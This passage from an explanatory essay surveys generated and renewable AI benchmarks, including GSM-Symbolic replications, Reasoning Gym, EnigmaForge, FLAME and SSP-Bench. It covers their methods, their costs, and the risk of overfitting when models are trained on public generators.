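The finding about irrelevant clauses held up better at first, as Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse when the clauses were added. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Opus wrote 945 new clauses, and scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses and judged only 117 of them clearly irrelevant. On the questions with those 117 clauses, no model's score fell by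 more than 2 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

Many of the rejected clauses were unclear. One said that some of a player's three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the total. The test included a version of GPT-4o from 2024, so the drop seems to have disappeared more because the questions were clearer than because the models were better.

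The filter may also have removed some fair but difficult questions, since a clause that one model easily recognises as irrelevant is probably easy for other models to ignore. Unclear wording doesn't explain every mistake in the original test. One question asked what Liam should pay *now*, and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview used last year's prices to calculate his bill.

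### Reasoning Gym

GSM-Symbolic's templates all came from one existing test. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 problem generators covering algebra, geometry, logic, graphs, games and other areas. Each generator comes with a program that checks answers, including for puzzles with many correct solutions.

The user can also set the difficulty, for example by choosing longer words to spell backwards or more points to connect in a graph problem. When the team moved from easy to hard settings, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 72 points on code tasks and 34 points on graph tasks. Testers could use these settings to keep a test from saturating. But spelling a longer word backwards requires more care and no new idea, so a harder setting may not measure the same thing as a harder question written by a person.

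Stojanovski and colleagues built Reasoning Gym mainly for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer's program rewards the right answers. This requires a huge supply of problems, a quick and reliable way to check answers, and a difficulty that can rise as the model improves. A renewable benchmark requires the same things, so nearly any program that generates good test problems can also generate good training problems.

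A model trained on a public generator can therefore do well on puzzles from unused seeds, just as networks in CoinRun did well on new levels after enough practice. New seeds prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but training on many of them can cause domain-specific overfitting. Training on generators is now common. *TRON* (2026) lists Reasoning Gym among several generators that developers use to train models on text, and adds 520 of its own for reasoning about images. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses another broad collection of generators to train models on completed examples instead of rewards.

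### Does the practice transfer?

If practice on generated puzzles helps only with those puzzles, it is preparation for the test. If it also helps with unrelated problems, the model has learned something more general. Stojanovski and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on some kinds of task and testing it on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
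| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |

Some of the gains are large, but they may not all come from better reasoning. The training also rewarded the model for formatting its answers correctly, which would help on every task in the collection. The geometry result may be an example. The model solves nearly half of MATH, a set of competition problems, so it would be odd for it to get less than 1% of these geometry tasks right unless something other than the geometry was causing errors.

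MATH and GSM8K are better evidence because they come from outside the collection. The 9.7-point gain on MATH is far too large to be chance. But Meta's Llama 3.2 3B gained only 1.1 points there after similar training, and the half-point gain that both models made on GSM8K is well within the margin of error. The scores on ARC puzzles fell slightly, which suggests that practice has to resemble ARC more closely to help. (The ARC Prize Foundation suspects developers of mass-producing exactly such lookalikes.)

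Mirzadeh and colleagues had found even less transfer. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 generated questions, each with one more clause than the usual school problem. The model did slightly better on other questions with one extra clause, but worse on questions with two. However, Stojanovski and colleagues cite Logic-RL, a project in which training on generated logic puzzles improved results on mathematics competitions.

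These were small models, so the amount of transfer in leading models could be quite different. The results do suggest that training on generated puzzles can both improve a model's reasoning more broadly and prepare it for that type of puzzle. If training raises a model's score by 30 points on new puzzles from the same generator and by 10 points on unrelated tests, the model has improved, but anyone who looks only at the generator's score will greatly overestimate how much. A generated benchmark therefore needs a second test from another source.

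### EnigmaForge

Generated puzzles usually come with an explicit question. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) instead gives the model a pile of old letters, receipts and logbook notes, and the model has to work out what the question is. The only instruction is to determine what the record requires and then do it.

The generator starts from a seed and creates a small world of facts, such as which signature is on which crate. It adds clues until only one world fits, then removes clues that reveal too much, so that the solver has to infer the facts. It uses the method described for the box puzzle to prove that the answer is unique, and a separate program confirms this by trying every possibility. To check that every clue is necessary, the generator removes each one in turn and confirms that a second solution appears. Finally, it turns the clues into prose and adds misleading documents. The easiest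 worlds have 8 unknowns and the hardest have 42.

Eisner tested 25 models on 600 puzzles in September 2026. A model succeeded only if it got every fact right and then took the action that the documents' rules required. When the question was hidden, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded only 22% of the time, although it was second best at recovering individual facts. Most models did 9 to 37 points better when the instructions stated the question.

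As in Humanity's First Exam, all-or-nothing scoring explains some of the spread. A model that gets each fact right 95% of the time, with mistakes at random, will get all 42 right only 12% of the time. But scoring can't explain the whole spread, because Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered facts about as well as Opus 5.5 yet completed 69% of all the tasks, compared with 40% for Opus.

Safety filters also distorted the results. Anthropic's filter blocked 585 of the 600 puzzles before Claude Fable 5.1 could attempt them, which put the model at the bottom of the table with a success rate of 1.7%. It did very well on the other 15. Eisner reports the blocked attempts separately and treats the affected scores as minimums.

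The proofs of uniqueness cover the formal puzzle but not the English text made from it. In the example that Eisner prints, one clue is supposed to convey that a consignment tag carried Juno's mark. But the text says that nothing in the record states this, and adds that "the absence is itself the record". A careful reader could fairly conclude that the tag's owner is unknown. A model may therefore lose points for reading a sentence in its ordinary sense, and the solver cannot detect this. Eisner also describes a note about Shakespeare as essential outside knowledge, but the eight clues determine all eight facts without it.

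The generator's code is public, so anyone can produce new puzzles. Eisner says that nothing has to stay secret because there is no fixed set of puzzles, but concedes that a company could train on the generator and overfit to it. The puzzles use six types of constraint and five settings, such as a hotel and an observatory. A model that had practised on 100,000 of them would no longer have to work out from the documents what question to answer, because the hidden question would always be of the same kind.

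### Questions from textbooks

A textbook gives a generator far more varied material than a list of constraints does. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe FLAME, a system that turns textbook chapters into multiple-choice questions. They used it on five books about machine learning and finance, leaving out the books' own exercises so that the system wouldn't copy them.

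One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the questions and another, Claude Opus 4.6, checks them:

1. The writer summarises the chapter's ideas and how they depend on one another.
2. It works out a chain of steps that leads to an answer, and only then writes a question that requires those steps.
3. It adds any missing information and removes references to the book.
4. The checker tests each step of the chain, confirms that the answer follows from it and confirms that the other options are wrong.
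5. If a question fails the last check, the writer repairs it. After three failed repairs, the system drops it.

Working out the solution first makes checking easier, because the checker only has to follow an argument rather than find one. The final set contains 1,854 of the 2,080 candidates.

Experts then solved a sample of the questions independently. They found 3 wrong answers in 100 machine-learning questions and none in 102 finance questions. They also examined 88 questions that Gemini or Claude had got wrong, and the benchmark's own answer was wrong for only 2 of them. This result is more reassuring, because faulty questions tend to be more common among those that strong models fail. About 5% of GSM8K's questions have errors, and Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, though those are much harder to check.

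The success of FLAME's checks doesn't extend to every kind of question. When Opus 4.6 wrote irrelevant clauses for *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the audit rejected nearly 88% of them, even though Opus had been instructed to avoid ambiguous ones. Opus itself, as the auditor, would have kept 36% instead of 12%. A checker can verify a definite chain of steps, but two competent checkers can disagree about whether a remark is irrelevant.

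### Cost, variety and bias

The 1,854 textbook questions cost $515 in model fees to generate, or about 28 cents each. Humanity's Last Exam paid about $200 in prizes per public question. But experts took 118 hours to check 290 of FLAME's questions, or about 24 minutes each. At that rate, checking the whole set would take about 750 hours. At $50 an hour, it would cost about $20 a question, some 70 times the cost of generating one. Generators have made questions cheap to write, and most of the remaining cost is in checking that they are sound. Formal puzzles avoid much of that cost because a solver checks the answers, but someone still has to read the prose.

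A large set can also contain less variety than its size suggests. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions but only 100 underlying problems. FLAME's makers told the writer to avoid questions solvable by the same mental steps as an earlier one, but a program still removed 151 near-duplicates afterwards.

Bias towards the generating model is harder to detect. Islam and colleagues tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written and checked the questions. If a question has two reasonable interpretations, the answer key will follow Gemini's, and Gemini may interpret the question the same way during the test. The expert checks limit this problem but do not rule it out. Even correct questions could favour Gemini's way of approaching a subject.

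In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) try to prevent this by taking the answers from outside the model. Their system generates tests of safety, privacy and factual accuracy. For factual questions, a language model writes the question, but the answer must come from a Wikipedia passage. For safety, the system builds harmful requests from a database of real incidents involving AI.

The system controls difficulty with a panel of small models, which attempt the questions while it is still writing them. If they all answer correctly, the system looks for harder topics. It then favours questions that only some models in a second panel can answer. When a share p of these models succeeds, it scores the question p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 if half succeed, 0.09 if nine in ten do and zero if all do. Questions also score higher if they differ from each other and from those in older tests. Neither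 panel includes the models in the final ranking, so the questions aren't fitted to those models in particular.

Another useful check, proposed by Deniz and colleagues, is to run the whole generator again and see whether the models rank in the same order. If they don't, the ranking depends too much on which questions the generator happened to produce.

Their results also show why a changed ranking doesn't prove that developers had prepared for the old test. On safety, the new ranking had almost no correlation with an older one built from nine fixed tests (a Kendall's tau of −0.02). But two of the nine tests measured harmful language in the answers instead of whether the model refused harmful requests. When the team left those two out, the correlation rose to 0.67, so most of the disagreement came from averaging two different kinds of test.

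### A teacher that keeps learning

SSP-Bench adjusts its questions to a panel, but only within areas that people have chosen in advance. Chollet's proposed teacher would go further and learn to invent new, solvable tasks for one system, its student, with complexity drawn from the outside world. The tasks have to be solvable because a teacher that looked only for failure could succeed by posing nonsense.

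POET, a system that Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs presented in 2019, has some of these features. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. A few numbers describe each course, such as the width of the gaps and the height of the stumps. POET changes these numbers to make new courses, and keeps a course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It gives priority to courses unlike the ones it already has. It also tries walkers on one another's courses, so that a skill learned on one can help on another. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers to learn when trained on them from scratch.

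POET adapts its tasks to the agents it trains and keeps them within the agents' reach, but it has no outside source of complexity. However long it runs, it produces only obstacle courses for walkers. It is also a training method and wasn't designed to compare systems from different developers.

Language models can invent a much wider range of tasks. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), a single model proposes small programming problems and then tries to solve them, while ordinary software runs the code to check that each problem is valid and each answer is correct. The model earns nothing for proposing a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise, it earns more the less often it solves the problem, so the formula comes close to rewarding problems that are "new yet solvable".

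The model was trained on human text and code, so its problems contain some complexity from outside the system. But the teacher has no information that the student lacks, and every problem must be checkable by running code. SSP-Bench, by contrast, draws on real-world documents and gives every model the same questions, but its generator does not learn new kinds of task from one run to the next.

A full version of Chollet's teacher would need to combine these abilities, and its tasks would still need checking. A solver can check a logic puzzle, and a computer can check a program by running it. For varied real-world tasks, the most dependable check so far is to have an expert spend 24 minutes on each one.
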